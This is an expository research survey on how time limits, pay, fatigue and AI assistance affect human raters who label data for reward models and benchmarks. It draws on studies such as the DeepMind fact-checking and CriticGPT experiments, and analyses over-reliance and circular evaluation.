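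A developer could instead spend the money on several quick raters. Five raters who each take 25 seconds and vote independently reach the right answer 83% of the time, about as often as one rater with 100 seconds. The five raters' paid time totals 125 seconds.

Reading time changes the comparison between several hurried raters and one slower rater. Sawarni and colleagues separate the time people need to take in the options from the time they spend weighing them, and note that for text, the time to take in the options may depend on what the text is like. If reading takes 20 seconds, a rater with a 25-second limit has five seconds left to decide, and accuracy falls from 69% to 59%. With a 100-second limit, it falls only from 84% to 81%. Five hurried raters together then reach 66%, well below the single slower rater's 81%.

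Most of the work in comparing long answers is reading them. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long responses to a difficult query. When they also had to mark the passages they liked and disliked, they took 455 seconds, only 9% more. A rater with one minute for the same pair would have time to read and compare only the openings.

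### When later evidence points the other way

Both formulas assume that the evidence favours the same answer throughout. For a chatbot's answers this is often false, because tone and layout are visible at once while errors take longer to find. Suppose that answer A reads better but contains a wrong sum. For the first 25 seconds the rater's evidence runs towards A at 0.1 per second. Then the rater starts checking, and it runs towards B at the same rate. For a deadline T of 25 seconds or more, with s again equal to 1, the probability of choosing A is

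P(A) = Φ( [2.5 − 0.1 × (T − 25)] / √T )

| Deadline | Average evidence for A | Raters who choose A |
|---|---|---|
| 25 s | 2.5 | 69% |
| 50 s | 0 | 50% |
| 100 s | −5 | 31% |
| 225 s | −17.5 | 12% |

Giving raters more time reverses the label here. At 50 seconds the votes split evenly, so a reward model trained on them would score the two answers equally, even though one has a serious fault that only some raters have found by then.

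Without a deadline, the threshold determines which response the rater chooses. A rater who is easily convinced may choose A before checking the sum, while a more demanding rater continues long enough to find the error. A higher threshold can therefore reverse the preference in this model, whereas in the simple model it makes the preference look stronger.

The 25-second label still suits a developer who wants to measure first impressions, but training on it rewards whatever readers notice in that time.

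### Using response times to train reward models

Strong preferences tend to produce fast decisions, so a rater's decision time can provide information that the choice alone does not. Sawarni and colleagues set the threshold and noise to 1 and code a choice as +1 for one answer and −1 for the other. The difference in reward between the two answers then equals the average choice divided by the average decision time.

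Decision times help most when one answer is much better than the other. If the reward difference is 3, raters pick the worse answer about once in 400 comparisons; if it is 4, about once in 3,000. Distinguishing these two cases using only choices would take thousands of labels. The average decision times are 0.33 and 0.25 in the model's units, and a much smaller sample can reveal that difference. In experiments on synthetic and partly synthetic data, including preferences between images, the method learned rewards more accurately than training on choices alone.

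Response times may also help when raters disagree. Suppose three-quarters of raters slightly prefer A, with a drift of 0.5, and a quarter strongly prefer B, with a drift of −2. With the same threshold and noise, A wins 55% of the votes, although the average preference, 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 2 = −0.125, favours B. This can't be seen from the choices alone, but B's supporters decide in about half the time. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), Echenique, Fallah and colleagues prove that choices and times together can recover the average preference even if each anonymous rater gives only one label. They assume that all raters share a threshold. Their real data came from people choosing between smaller rewards soon and larger ones later, which involves much less reading than comparing two chatbot answers. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference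 Modeling* (2026) reaches a similar theoretical result for a model that must adapt to new kinds of rater.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, are more cautious about what a fast answer means, because some people work faster and some texts take longer. Their method compares times only within groups, such as one rater's labels, and uses only their order. In simulations, it matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training using only 61% to 83% as much data. Those response times were simulated, and the test on language models used agreement between annotators, instead of response times, as the sign of a strong preference.

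Tools further weaken the link between how quickly a rater votes and how strongly they prefer an answer. A rater who spends four minutes finding the page that proves an answer wrong may have a very strong preference despite voting very slowly. In the example with the wrong sum, the fast votes go to A and the slow ones to B, so a method that treats faster votes as stronger preferences would give extra weight to the raters who missed the error. Grouping labels by rater wouldn't solve this, because the same person may check one answer and skim the next, so a developer would need to know what the rater did with the time spent on each label.

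### Judgments that a short look can settle

The best-known result in favour of time limits comes from search engine research. Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, asked crowd workers whether documents were relevant to a topic and compared their answers with those of editorial judges. Workers with a time limit agreed more closely with the judges than workers without one, and the best limit was 25 to 30 seconds per document.

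A time limit could never help an ideal rater, who could choose to finish in 30 seconds without one. The gain must therefore come from how people use their time. In this experiment the document disappeared when the time was up, so workers had to read it straight away. *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (Lim, Larson and colleagues, 2025) cites laboratory research in which tighter limits improved selective attention, and a web search study in which they reduced distracted browsing. It also cites research on students, whose reading comprehension improved under mild time pressure and declined under severe pressure.

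Raters can also judge relevance quickly, because a document's subject is usually clear from its title and scattered phrases. *Hear Me Out* (2023) cites an experiment in which people took about 10 seconds to judge a document of 100 words and about 25 seconds for one of 1,000 words. Nobody reads 1,000 words in 25 seconds, so these people were skimming. Skimming may be enough to decide what a document is about, but it would not be enough to decide whether the document is true.

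Lim and colleagues found a similar pattern with pictures. They showed 30 people photographs of dogs for 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds and asked them to identify the breed from ten options. Extra viewing time made less and less difference. Combining several people's answers preserved most of the quality and also identified the images that needed more time. The limit applied only to viewing, and participants had unlimited time to click an answer.

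Even within one kind of task, workers who take longer can be more accurate on some items and less accurate on others. In *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems*, Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues (2015) studied workers who decided whether a web page described a name mentioned in a news article. For 13 items with enough judgments, they compared the time each worker took with whether the worker was right. The correlation was strongly positive for three items, strongly negative for two, and not significant for the rest. By chance alone, fewer than one of the 13 correlations would be significant on average, so some of the variation is probably real, though each correlation rested on few judgments.

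This may be because some items took longer to check than others. Workers could match "Switzerland" to the page on Switzerland at a glance, and one group's best judgments took 5 to 20 seconds. But "Southern Avenue" could refer to many things, so a careful worker had to open the page.

These correlations don't show what would happen if everyone had more time. In the table of three raters, the cautious rater is slower and more accurate than the ordinary one, which produces a positive correlation between time and accuracy. The correlation is negative when the ordinary rater is compared with the informed one, who is faster and more accurate. On an easy item, the slow workers may be the confused ones, and giving the fast workers another minute wouldn't make them less accurate. Measuring the effect of time requires an experiment that
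assigns the limits, like the one Maddalena and colleagues ran.

### Judgments that need the whole text

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) is a reading test whose questions usually can't be answered after a short look at the text. Each question has four options and is about a story or article of about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words). Timed readers saw the question first and then had 45 seconds to find the answer, using the browser's search function if they wanted. Others read the whole text without a time limit.

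The timed readers got 48.2% right. If they guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew about 31% of the answers. Untimed readers agreed with the gold labels 91.2% of the time, but they had helped to set those labels. New untimed readers, whose answers didn't count towards the labels, provide a fairer figure. Their majority vote was right on 93.5% of a sample of questions. On 49.9% of the final questions, most timed readers failed, so a majority vote among them would have produced a wrong label or none. The new untimed readers got 89.1% of those questions right.

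The test exaggerates the gap between timed and untimed readers by design, because Pang and colleagues paid question writers a bonus when timed readers failed a question that untimed readers could answer. Skill at searching also mattered, since timed readers improved from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last. An experienced rater's one-minute label may therefore differ a good deal from a beginner's.

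*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used passages from the same collection, with two options per question. A pilot compared longer limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds and found almost no difference in accuracy. Readers were slightly less accurate with 120 seconds than with 90.

The smooth curve of the deadline formula fits this badly. Two minutes is still far too little to read the passage, so an extra minute allows more skimming but adds little understanding. Accuracy may stay flat over a range of short limits and rise only when people have time to read the whole text. In Pang's untimed task, one passage and its 20 questions took 50 to 60 minutes. A developer who doubles a short limit and sees no improvement therefore can't conclude that time doesn't matter.

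Showing readers relevant excerpts helped more than giving them extra time. In the main experiment, where everyone had 90 seconds, readers who saw the passage along with short excerpts that people had selected to support each option were more accurate than those who saw only the passage. They also finished faster, in a median of 54 seconds rather than 69. In drift-diffusion terms, the excerpts raised the drift rate.

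### Judgments where the first impression misleads

False news headlines come closest to the example of the wrong sum, because many of them are written to be believed quickly. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake News, Fast and Slow*, had 1,635 people judge headlines twice. They first had to answer quickly while holding something else in memory, and then could reconsider without either constraint. People believed false headlines less after reconsidering, while belief in true headlines did not fall in the same way. Reconsidering didn't increase the political divide, which counts against the theory that people use extra thought mainly to defend their own side.

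Participants gave their first answers under both time pressure and a memory task, so the experiment measures the effect of deliberation, not of time alone. Its result agrees with correlational evidence in the review *Determinants of individuals' belief in fake news*, which reports that people more inclined to override their intuitions are better at telling false headlines from real ones.

This result is compatible with the finding of Aslett and colleagues that people who searched the web believed false articles more, because the two groups used the extra time differently. People who reconsider a headline compare it with what they already know, and an absurd claim looks worse the longer they think about it. Those who search may instead spend that time reading pages that repeat the claim.

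### A limit, the time spent and the pay

A dataset's stated time limit, such as five minutes per item, seldom matches the time raters take. Parrish's readers typically submitted their answers well before the 90 seconds were up, and those who spent longer on average were no more accurate. Raters can also overrun, as in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), where the researchers recommended 20 to 30 minutes for a set of annotations and people took 35 on average.

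The time a rater spends on a comparison is an unreliable sign of care. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared pairs of short stories on six qualities. Their median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The fastest was an English major and professional reader, who may have noticed more than slower raters despite spending less time.

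Qarout, Checco and Demartini (2016), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance and Order on Crowdsourced Relevance Judgments*, found that a minimum time helps catch careless work but does little else. Every worker who judged 30 documents in under 500 seconds, or about 17 seconds each, was less than 80% accurate. Among those who took between 500 and 1,800 seconds, accuracy mostly ranged from 60% to 100%.

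Paying raters per judgment can encourage them to work faster even when there is no time limit. The workers in Venanzi's data earned $0.01 per judgment. At that rate, a worker who spent 80 seconds on each judgment would have made 45 cents an hour, and one who spent five seconds would have made $7.20. Across all items, the American workers' judgments were most accurate when they took between 80 and 1,500 seconds, so the pay discouraged the most accurate work.

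A bonus for correct answers helps, but may not remove the incentive to hurry. Parrish and colleagues paid $0.15 per question plus $0.40 if the answer was right. They calculated that a worker who took 90 seconds per question and was right 65% of the time would earn $16.40 an hour. A worker who guessed between the two options every 15 seconds would have earned $84 an hour if nobody had noticed. They also included test questions to catch inattentive workers, and such checks may do more than the bonus to keep raters reading.

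In the drift-diffusion model, a time limit fixes the decision time T, while paying raters per item lowers the evidence threshold a, so the two need different remedies. Raising the limit from two minutes to ten changes little if raters are paid per item and stop after one minute.

Time limits can also make pay fairer. Lim and colleagues cite a case in which a flat payment, based on the average time in a pilot study, cost the researchers 168% more than paying for the hours people actually worked. In another case, a flat payment left workers 16% short of the intended wage. A limit makes the workload predictable, and participants in Lim and colleagues' own study preferred the shorter limits. Those participants were identifying dogs, though, and a limit that suits that task could force raters to guess when they judge a page of legal advice.

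### Tired and emotional raters

Raters work less effectively at the end of a long day. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), five annotators looked for unstated premises in political tweets. They consistently reported that the amount and quality of their work dropped markedly after two hours. If tiredness halves a rater's drift, accuracy at a 100-second deadline falls from 84% to 69%, and the rater needs 400 seconds to get back to 84%.

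Developers can look for fatigue by tracking raters' pace during a session. The researchers in the story experiment did this and found a steady pace, which is some evidence against rushing. But a tired rater may keep the same pace and take in less, so repeating a few early items near the end would be a more direct check.

What a rater has just seen can also affect their labels. When 90% of the documents were irrelevant, Qarout's workers were most precise if the relevant ones came first. When the relevant ones came last, workers wrongly marked many more documents as relevant, perhaps because a long run of irrelevant ones had loosened their idea of relevance. Everyone in that group saw the relevant documents last, so they shared the error.

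In *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news*, people who felt more emotion at the time, pleasant or unpleasant, were more likely to believe false headlines. Encouraging people to rely on emotion also increased this belief compared with a control group. Raters who spend their shift reading distressing material may therefore share this bias, and a longer time limit may not help if it increases their exposure.

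### The five-minute rule in Humanity's Last Exam

Time budgets also affect the gold labels that developers use to test models. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions that the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in 2025. Specialists wrote the questions and answers, and expert reviewers approved them. FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, reported that the instructions did not require reviewers to fully verify the reasoning behind an answer if this would take more than five minutes. Reviewers could spend longer if they chose, so this was not a time limit.

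In July 2025, FutureHouse audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam with an AI agent that searches scientific papers, and human experts checked a sample. It estimated that published evidence directly contradicted about 29% of the answers. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson, a synthetic element of which physicists have made only a few atoms. In five minutes, a reviewer could confirm that oganesson is in the noble gas column of the periodic table. The reviewer would need longer to learn that chemists expect it to be a reactive solid, and to consider whether a few atoms that lasted about a millisecond count as a gas on Earth.

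The exam's organisers then had experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, and reported disagreement with about 18% of the answers. The two figures are hard to compare because they measure different things, conflict with the literature and disagreement between experts, and come from different sets of questions. The organisers have since started a separate version that they can revise as people report errors. Neither review shows how many errors the five-minute rule caused, because nobody had reviewers check the same questions with and without it.

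The way the organisers selected questions made a short review riskier. They kept questions that leading AI models had failed, and a model that answers correctly will appear to fail if the key is wrong. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key, and models match 80% of the correct keys but only 5% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 submitted questions, 19 with a correct key and nearly 5 with a wrong one would survive, raising the share of wrong keys from 5% to 20% before review. If reviewers caught half of the wrong keys, 11% of the questions in the finished test would still have one. Reviewers would have to catch about nine in ten to bring that below 3%.

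## AI help for raters

An AI assistant can do much of the checking that a rater doesn't have time for in a five-minute review. It can run a dozen searches and quote the relevant lines before the rater has finished reading the answer. It can also tell the rater what to conclude, which can lead to over-reliance. Over-reliance occurs when a rater follows the assistant's wrong judgment but would have judged better alone.

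### From search results to verdicts

Suppose a rater has to judge whether the Post Office Savings Bank opened in 1871. An AI assistant can leave most of that decision to the rater or almost none of it.

| Form of help | What the rater might see | What the rater still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | Links and snippets from the assistant's queries | Find the relevant pages and weigh them |
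| Selected quotations | A line from a history of the bank that gives 1861 | Decide whether the source is reliable and settles the matter |
| Reasoning | An argument that this source contradicts the claim | Check the argument |
| Verdict | "Inaccurate" | Accept it or not |
| Verdict with confidence | "Inaccurate (90%)" | Accept it or not, given how often such verdicts are right |
| Opposing arguments | A case for 1861 and a case for 1871 | Decide which case is stronger |

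The assistant does more of the judging in each row from the first to the fifth. Opposing arguments don't fit this order, because the assistant argues a lot but leaves the decision to the rater.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, an early assistant that gives raters written critiques, to point out faults in code. Contractors who started from its comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the model did by itself. The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When it flagged a problem, second raters who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating that much for only 6% of these answers. These figures aren't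 directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and some raters may have agreed because the critique was persuasive. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics could remove some human biases from labels while adding new, consistent ones.

OpenAI has since built a code reviewer that can read a whole project and run the code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe CriticGPT as unsuitable for practical deployment. They call over-reliance a serious risk for the new reviewer too, because a team may treat a review with no comments as a guarantee.

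### Google DeepMind's AI fact-checker

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, has the most detailed comparison of these forms of help. The study used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Crowd workers saw the whole answer and judged whether one sentence in it was accurate, meaning that every claim in the sentence was true. All the workers could research online, so "unaided" in this study means only that they had no AI assistant.

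The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained on fact-checks written by people. It listed the claims in a sentence, searched the web, picked out exact quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the majority verdict of the rest. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with the majority, so it could range from 50% to 100%.

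Individual raters matched the gold labels 75.1% of the time, their majority vote 80.6% (84.7% in the paper's appendix), and the AI 87.7%. Raters could still improve on the AI's labels for sentences where its own runs disagreed, which is where it made many of its mistakes. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the raters' majority vote.

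Jain and colleagues therefore kept the AI's label where its confidence was above 62% and used the raters' vote elsewhere. The combined labels matched 89.3% of the gold labels, more than either the AI's or the raters' labels alone. The gain is small because people decided only 280 sentences. Raising accuracy on those by 10.8 points yields about 30 more correct labels, or 1.6% of the full set. Perfect raters would have raised agreement with the gold labels to only about 93.5%, because the AI also made mistakes when it was confident.

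The routing depends on the AI being less confident where it is more likely to be wrong, and on people making their mistakes in different places. The team chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which it reported the result. This somewhat inflates the score, though a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

### Ten versions of the screen

Next, the team tested which form of help would improve people's judgment on the uncertain sentences. It split crowd workers into ten groups averaging about 72 people each. One group worked unaided. The others saw different combinations of the assistant's search results, quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, or two of its outputs arguing for opposite verdicts. Because every group judged sentences from the same set, the difference between an aided group and the unaided one estimates the effect of the help that group saw.

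Only the display with search results and selected quotations brought a statistically significant improvement. Raters who saw it were right 73.3% of the time. Unaided raters were right 67.3% of the time according to the paper's statistical analysis, or 69.3% according to a figure caption. The lower number fits the paper's separate scores for sentences the AI got right and wrong, so the gain was probably six percentage points rather than four.

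Raters shown search results without selected quotations scored 68.7%, almost the same as the unaided group, and took the longest. Those shown reasoning, verdicts or confidence scored slightly higher than the unaided group, but the differences could be due to chance. Raters shown opposing arguments scored lowest, at 64.9%.

Jain and colleagues split the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right, to see why verdicts didn't help more. The 45% in the table can be calculated from the other figures in its row.

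| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Adding reasoning and verdicts gave raters the largest benefit where the AI was right and a large loss where it was wrong. That loss is the study's measure of over-reliance. Sentences the AI gets wrong also tend to be hard for people, so the unaided group's 61.5% is needed to tell how many of the aided raters' mistakes came from following the AI.

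The losses occurred despite repeated on-screen warnings that the assistant could be wrong. Telling raters how confident the AI was didn't prevent the losses either, although its confidence on these sentences never exceeded 62% and the display described even 65% as low. Offering raters a bonus of an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy also didn't reduce over-reliance.

Showing raters the AI's verdict with a confidence score significantly lowered their accuracy on items the AI got wrong. Showing the verdict alone also lowered it, but not significantly. The two estimated effects may have been almost the same size, so the experiment is weak evidence that the confidence score made the difference. The overall benefit of quotations is also somewhat uncertain. Its p-value was 0.023, which would not pass a strict correction for nine comparisons with the unaided group, and raters did not score significantly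 higher with quotations than with most of the other displays.

The split also depends only on the AI's final verdict. The AI may have found the right page but misread it, and the quotations would then help a rater despite the wrong verdict. Jain and colleagues suggest this as a reason raters with quotations did no worse on the AI's mistakes.

### When a verdict is worth showing

The best display depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right on a share p of items, aided raters' accuracy is

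accuracy = p · a_right + (1 − p) · a_wrong

where a_right and a_wrong are the raters' accuracy when the AI is right and wrong. With the figures from the table, showing verdicts and reasoning beats giving no help once p is above about 53%. It beats showing quotations alone only once p is above about 74%. By then the AI is nearly as accurate as the people it is helping, and above about 76% it does better without them. Only in the narrow band between 74% and 76% would adding the verdict be the best choice.

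This calculation leaves out majority votes and assumes that a_right and a_wrong stay the same on easier sentences, though they would change slightly. It still explains why Jain and colleagues later found that using different displays at different levels of confidence, with the AI alone at the highest level, did no better than routing with a single display.

An earlier experiment gives a similar crossing point. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowd workers to judge claims written to fool people. Accuracy was 59% without help, 73% with passages from Wikipedia and 74% with an explanation from ChatGPT that included its verdict. Judging a claim took about a minute with an explanation and two and a half minutes with passages. When the explanation was wrong, people who saw it were right 35% of the time, compared with 49% for those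 without help and 54% for those with passages. By the same formula, explanations lead to higher accuracy than passages once they are right more than about 70% of the time. ChatGPT's were right 78% of the time, so overall accuracy was nearly the same with either form of help. A developer who compared only the overall scores would have chosen explanations for their speed and missed that, when ChatGPT was wrong, they left people less accurate than no help at all.

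*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared explanations and retrieved passages as aids for people checking AI answers against a document. Both made checking faster than reading the document unaided, but explanations led people to miss more wrong answers. For more complex checks, people may have been more accurate with the whole document than with either aid, which suggests that selected passages can leave out context a rater needs.

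The benefits of AI help can outweigh the harm from over-reliance. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an assistant helped people check whether court cases met the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against a party who has not responded. People caught most of its mistakes, and its correct advice helped them more than the mistakes they followed hurt them. The assistant outperformed unaided reviewers on every requirement, so most of its advice was worth taking. On DeepMind's 280 sentences, by contrast, the AI was less accurate than the people it advised.

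An assistant can also narrow the options without choosing between them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where its first choice was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second gain could be due to chance. People seem to have kept judging for themselves, perhaps because they had no single answer to accept without thinking.

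### Opposing arguments

The poor result for opposing arguments in DeepMind's experiment partly reflects how the team implemented them. The team displayed two runs that had reached opposite verdicts together, rather than training its model to argue for both sides. This gave raters twice as much text as the next longest display. Their accuracy was no different from the unaided group's whether the AI was right or wrong, so they may have ignored much of the text.

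*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate between AI systems to 57.6% after it, in experiments with 507 people in total. The baseline was the judges' prior beliefs, whereas DeepMind's unaided raters could search the web. A debate can help more when someone would otherwise have only a hunch. Jain and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from earlier research, in which debate mainly helped judges who couldn't see information that the debaters had.

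The newer study also tested whether the benefit carried over to related topics. Accuracy on those topics rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so the rise is not evidence that the benefit carried over.

Si and colleagues tried a simpler version in which ChatGPT wrote one explanation for each side. People relied less on wrong explanations, but were no more accurate overall than people who read the Wikipedia passages. One problem is that a model asked to defend a false claim will usually produce an argument for it. When asked to argue against the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons, ChatGPT cited the planet's 14 known moons as a contradiction.

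### How much of the gain came from practice

Jain and colleagues combined routing with the best display by collecting more ratings with search results and quotations, enough for a majority vote on each of the 280 uncertain sentences. The vote was right on 84.5% of them. Routing with these votes matched 91.3% of all gold labels, compared with 89.3% for routing with unaided raters and 87.7% for the AI alone.

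The two-point improvement over unaided routing may not be due entirely to the quotations. The unaided votes came from the first wave of ratings, and the aided votes came later, from a pool that included people who had already taken part. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have helped.

In the third wave, raters working without AI help rated all 1,918 sentences again and were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% in the first wave. Routing with unaided votes now reached 90.3% accuracy, so half of the two-point improvement appeared without any AI help, even though there were fewer ratings per sentence. Some of the difference may be due to selection, since raters who are good at fact-checking may be more inclined to come back.

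With these more experienced raters, quotations no longer made a significant difference. On the uncertain sentences, unaided raters were right 74.1% of the time, compared with 70.0% for raters who saw everything, including verdicts and confidence. In the earlier wave, raters who saw verdicts and reasoning but no confidence score were right 69.8% of the time, slightly more often than the unaided raters in that wave. Unaided raters had therefore overtaken aided raters, whose accuracy had barely changed. When people defer to an assistant, their accuracy depends more on the assistant's skill and less on their own, so they benefit less from practice.

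A developer who tests an AI assistant on new raters and then keeps using it for a year may end up with worse labels. Repeating the test with unaided raters from time to time would reveal this.

### The labels behind the accuracy figures

Every percentage in DeepMind's study measures agreement with gold labels, which also came from people. Three raters trained in fact-checking judged each sentence, and the majority verdict became the gold label. The researchers dropped any sentence that at least one rater thought contained nothing to check. They reviewed some of the labels and found them very accurate.

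The study relies most on the labels for uncertain sentences, where the AI's runs disagree, and these labels are probably the least reliable. The runs tend to disagree when the evidence is mixed or the wording is vague, which makes the sentences hard for trained people too. Suppose each trained rater is right on 85% of the uncertain sentences and their errors are independent. A majority of three would then be right on about 94%, so a flawless rater would be marked wrong on about one sentence in 17. If the trained raters tended to make the same errors, the majority would be wrong more often.

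The scoring rules also affect the results. Raters could call a sentence "unsupported" or "disputed", and the analysis counted both as inaccurate. It always counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer. A careful rater who found good sources on both sides and admitted being unable to decide scored no better than one who guessed wrong. An assistant that made raters more willing to choose an answer could raise their accuracy on this measure without teaching them anything about the sentence.

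### Suggestions on questions without a right answer

In a fact-checking experiment, researchers can compare raters' answers with gold labels that someone else produced. But when the judgment is subjective, they often use the raters' majority answer as the gold label, so an assistant that influenced the raters also influenced the gold label.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 410 annotators. One set of 200 quotations came from community conversations in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccines. Annotators chose which themes each quotation expressed, such as mistrust or the influence of family. Five people labelled each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, either as plain text, as text that disclosed its AI origin, or as options already highlighted on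 the form.

Annotators adopted the suggestions readily. The average overlap between the crowd's labels and GPT-4's was 40% without suggestions and between 81% and 87% with them, depending on the display. Full agreement among the five annotators matched GPT-4's labels 8% of the time in the unaided group and 38% of the time with highlighted options.

GPT-4's suggestions didn't save time. Unaided annotators took 54 seconds per quotation on average, and those with suggestions took between 66 and 79. Part of the increase came from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators with suggestions reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task, but they failed basic checks of understanding about as often as the others.

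The AI help also changed which motives appeared common among New Yorkers. In the unaided labels, "basing decisions on data" was the rarest of the personal motives for vaccine decisions, with four quotations. With GPT-4's text suggestions, it appeared 19 times and tied for second most common. A health department could reasonably plan a different campaign depending on which set of labels it used.

Raters are more likely to accept a suggestion when disagreeing takes effort. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked suggested values for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. People who had to supply the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion made fewer corrections and accepted more errors. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. The best predictor of performance was a person's attitude to AI, measured a week earlier,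 and people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. Requiring raters to justify every disagreement with the assistant may therefore discourage them from disagreeing, even if the requirement is meant as quality control.

When raters share AI suggestions, their independent errors can become shared errors, which a majority vote can't correct. In the earlier example, five independent raters who were each right 70% of the time reached about 84% by majority vote. If all five instead follow the same suggestions, which are right 80% of the time, each rater improves by ten points, but the majority falls to 80% because all five always give the same answer. Their agreement rises to 100% even though the majority label is less accurate. Beck and colleagues make the same point about earlier studies that used agreement between annotators as evidence that AI suggestions improve labels.

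### Grading a model with labels it helped to make

Schroeder and colleagues then used the labels to grade the models by F1 score, which combines the share of a model's chosen themes that are correct with the share of correct themes that it chose. The models did not change, but each scored higher against labels made with its help. GPT-4 scored 0.47 on average against unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. For Llama, an open model from Meta, the scores were 0.44 and 0.79.

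A label made with a model's help is weak evidence about that model, because part of the model's score measures how often raters accepted its suggestions. This can mislead a developer who is comparing two models. Suppose unaided raters would always give the correct yes-or-no verdict, model X is right on 70% of items, model Y is right on 80%, and their errors are independent. Raters who see X's verdicts adopt them on 60% of items and judge the rest for themselves.

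| | True accuracy | Score against labels made with X's help |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 70% | 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 70% = 88% |
| Model Y | 80% | 0.6 × 62% + 0.4 × 80% = 69% |

The 62% is how often the two models agree, either because both are right (56%) or because both are wrong (6%). The worse model now leads by 19 points. If the next version of X were trained on these labels, it would learn to repeat many of X's mistakes.

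The higher scores in Schroeder's experiment could reflect better labels. GPT-4 may have reminded people of themes they had overlooked, and annotators found its suggestions helpful. But we can't tell from agreement with GPT-4 whether the labels were better. The community workers who drew up the New York themes had also labelled quotations, so comparing both sets of crowd labels with theirs would be a useful test.

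Asking people to judge before they see the AI's output avoids its most direct influence on them. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) did this at the language-learning company Duolingo, where annotators inferred traits such as a speaker's age group from short sentences. A senior expert then checked a random sample of the labels, along with selected cases where an annotator and a language model disagreed. Checking disagreements can bring back some of the circularity, because if the expert looks only at those cases, every correction moves a label towards the model, and mistakes that the annotator and the model share go unnoticed. The random checks protect against that. A language model had also helped the experts refine the guidelines, so the annotators' judgments were not entirely free of its influence.

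*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) objects that having people judge first leaves them without any support. It proposes that experts write down what information a good answer must contain, and that the AI only check answers for that information. Experts then set the standard, but someone still has to check whether the AI recognises the information when it is there.

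### Chatbots that nobody mentioned

Raters can also consult an AI assistant without telling anyone. A developer may then record a label as unaided when the rater actually used an unknown chatbot with an unknown prompt.

Estimates of how many raters use AI vary widely. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a short survey on drones and privacy in July and August 2025 and recorded participants' keystrokes. They mainly looked for people who copied survey questions and pasted in outside text, and also counted those who admitted to using AI. This flagged 8% of participants recruited through Prolific and 83.7% of those recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each group had about 50 people, so the true Prolific rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. The Mechanical Turk figure may include other kinds of fraud, since 41% of participants there had closely related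 internet addresses.

Earlier estimates mostly fall between these two. Xu and Malkin cite a study that put the rate at 33% to 46% among Mechanical Turk workers summarising text, and another in which 34% of survey participants admitted it. These numbers can't show a trend because the studies differed in platform, task and detection method.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers they believed came from a language model. Over half of the 44 excluded such answers, but 13.6% kept them without special treatment. Some of the other 56 may have received such answers without noticing, since researchers with more than five years' experience reported them more often. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted to using generative AI to fill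 in parts of the survey itself.

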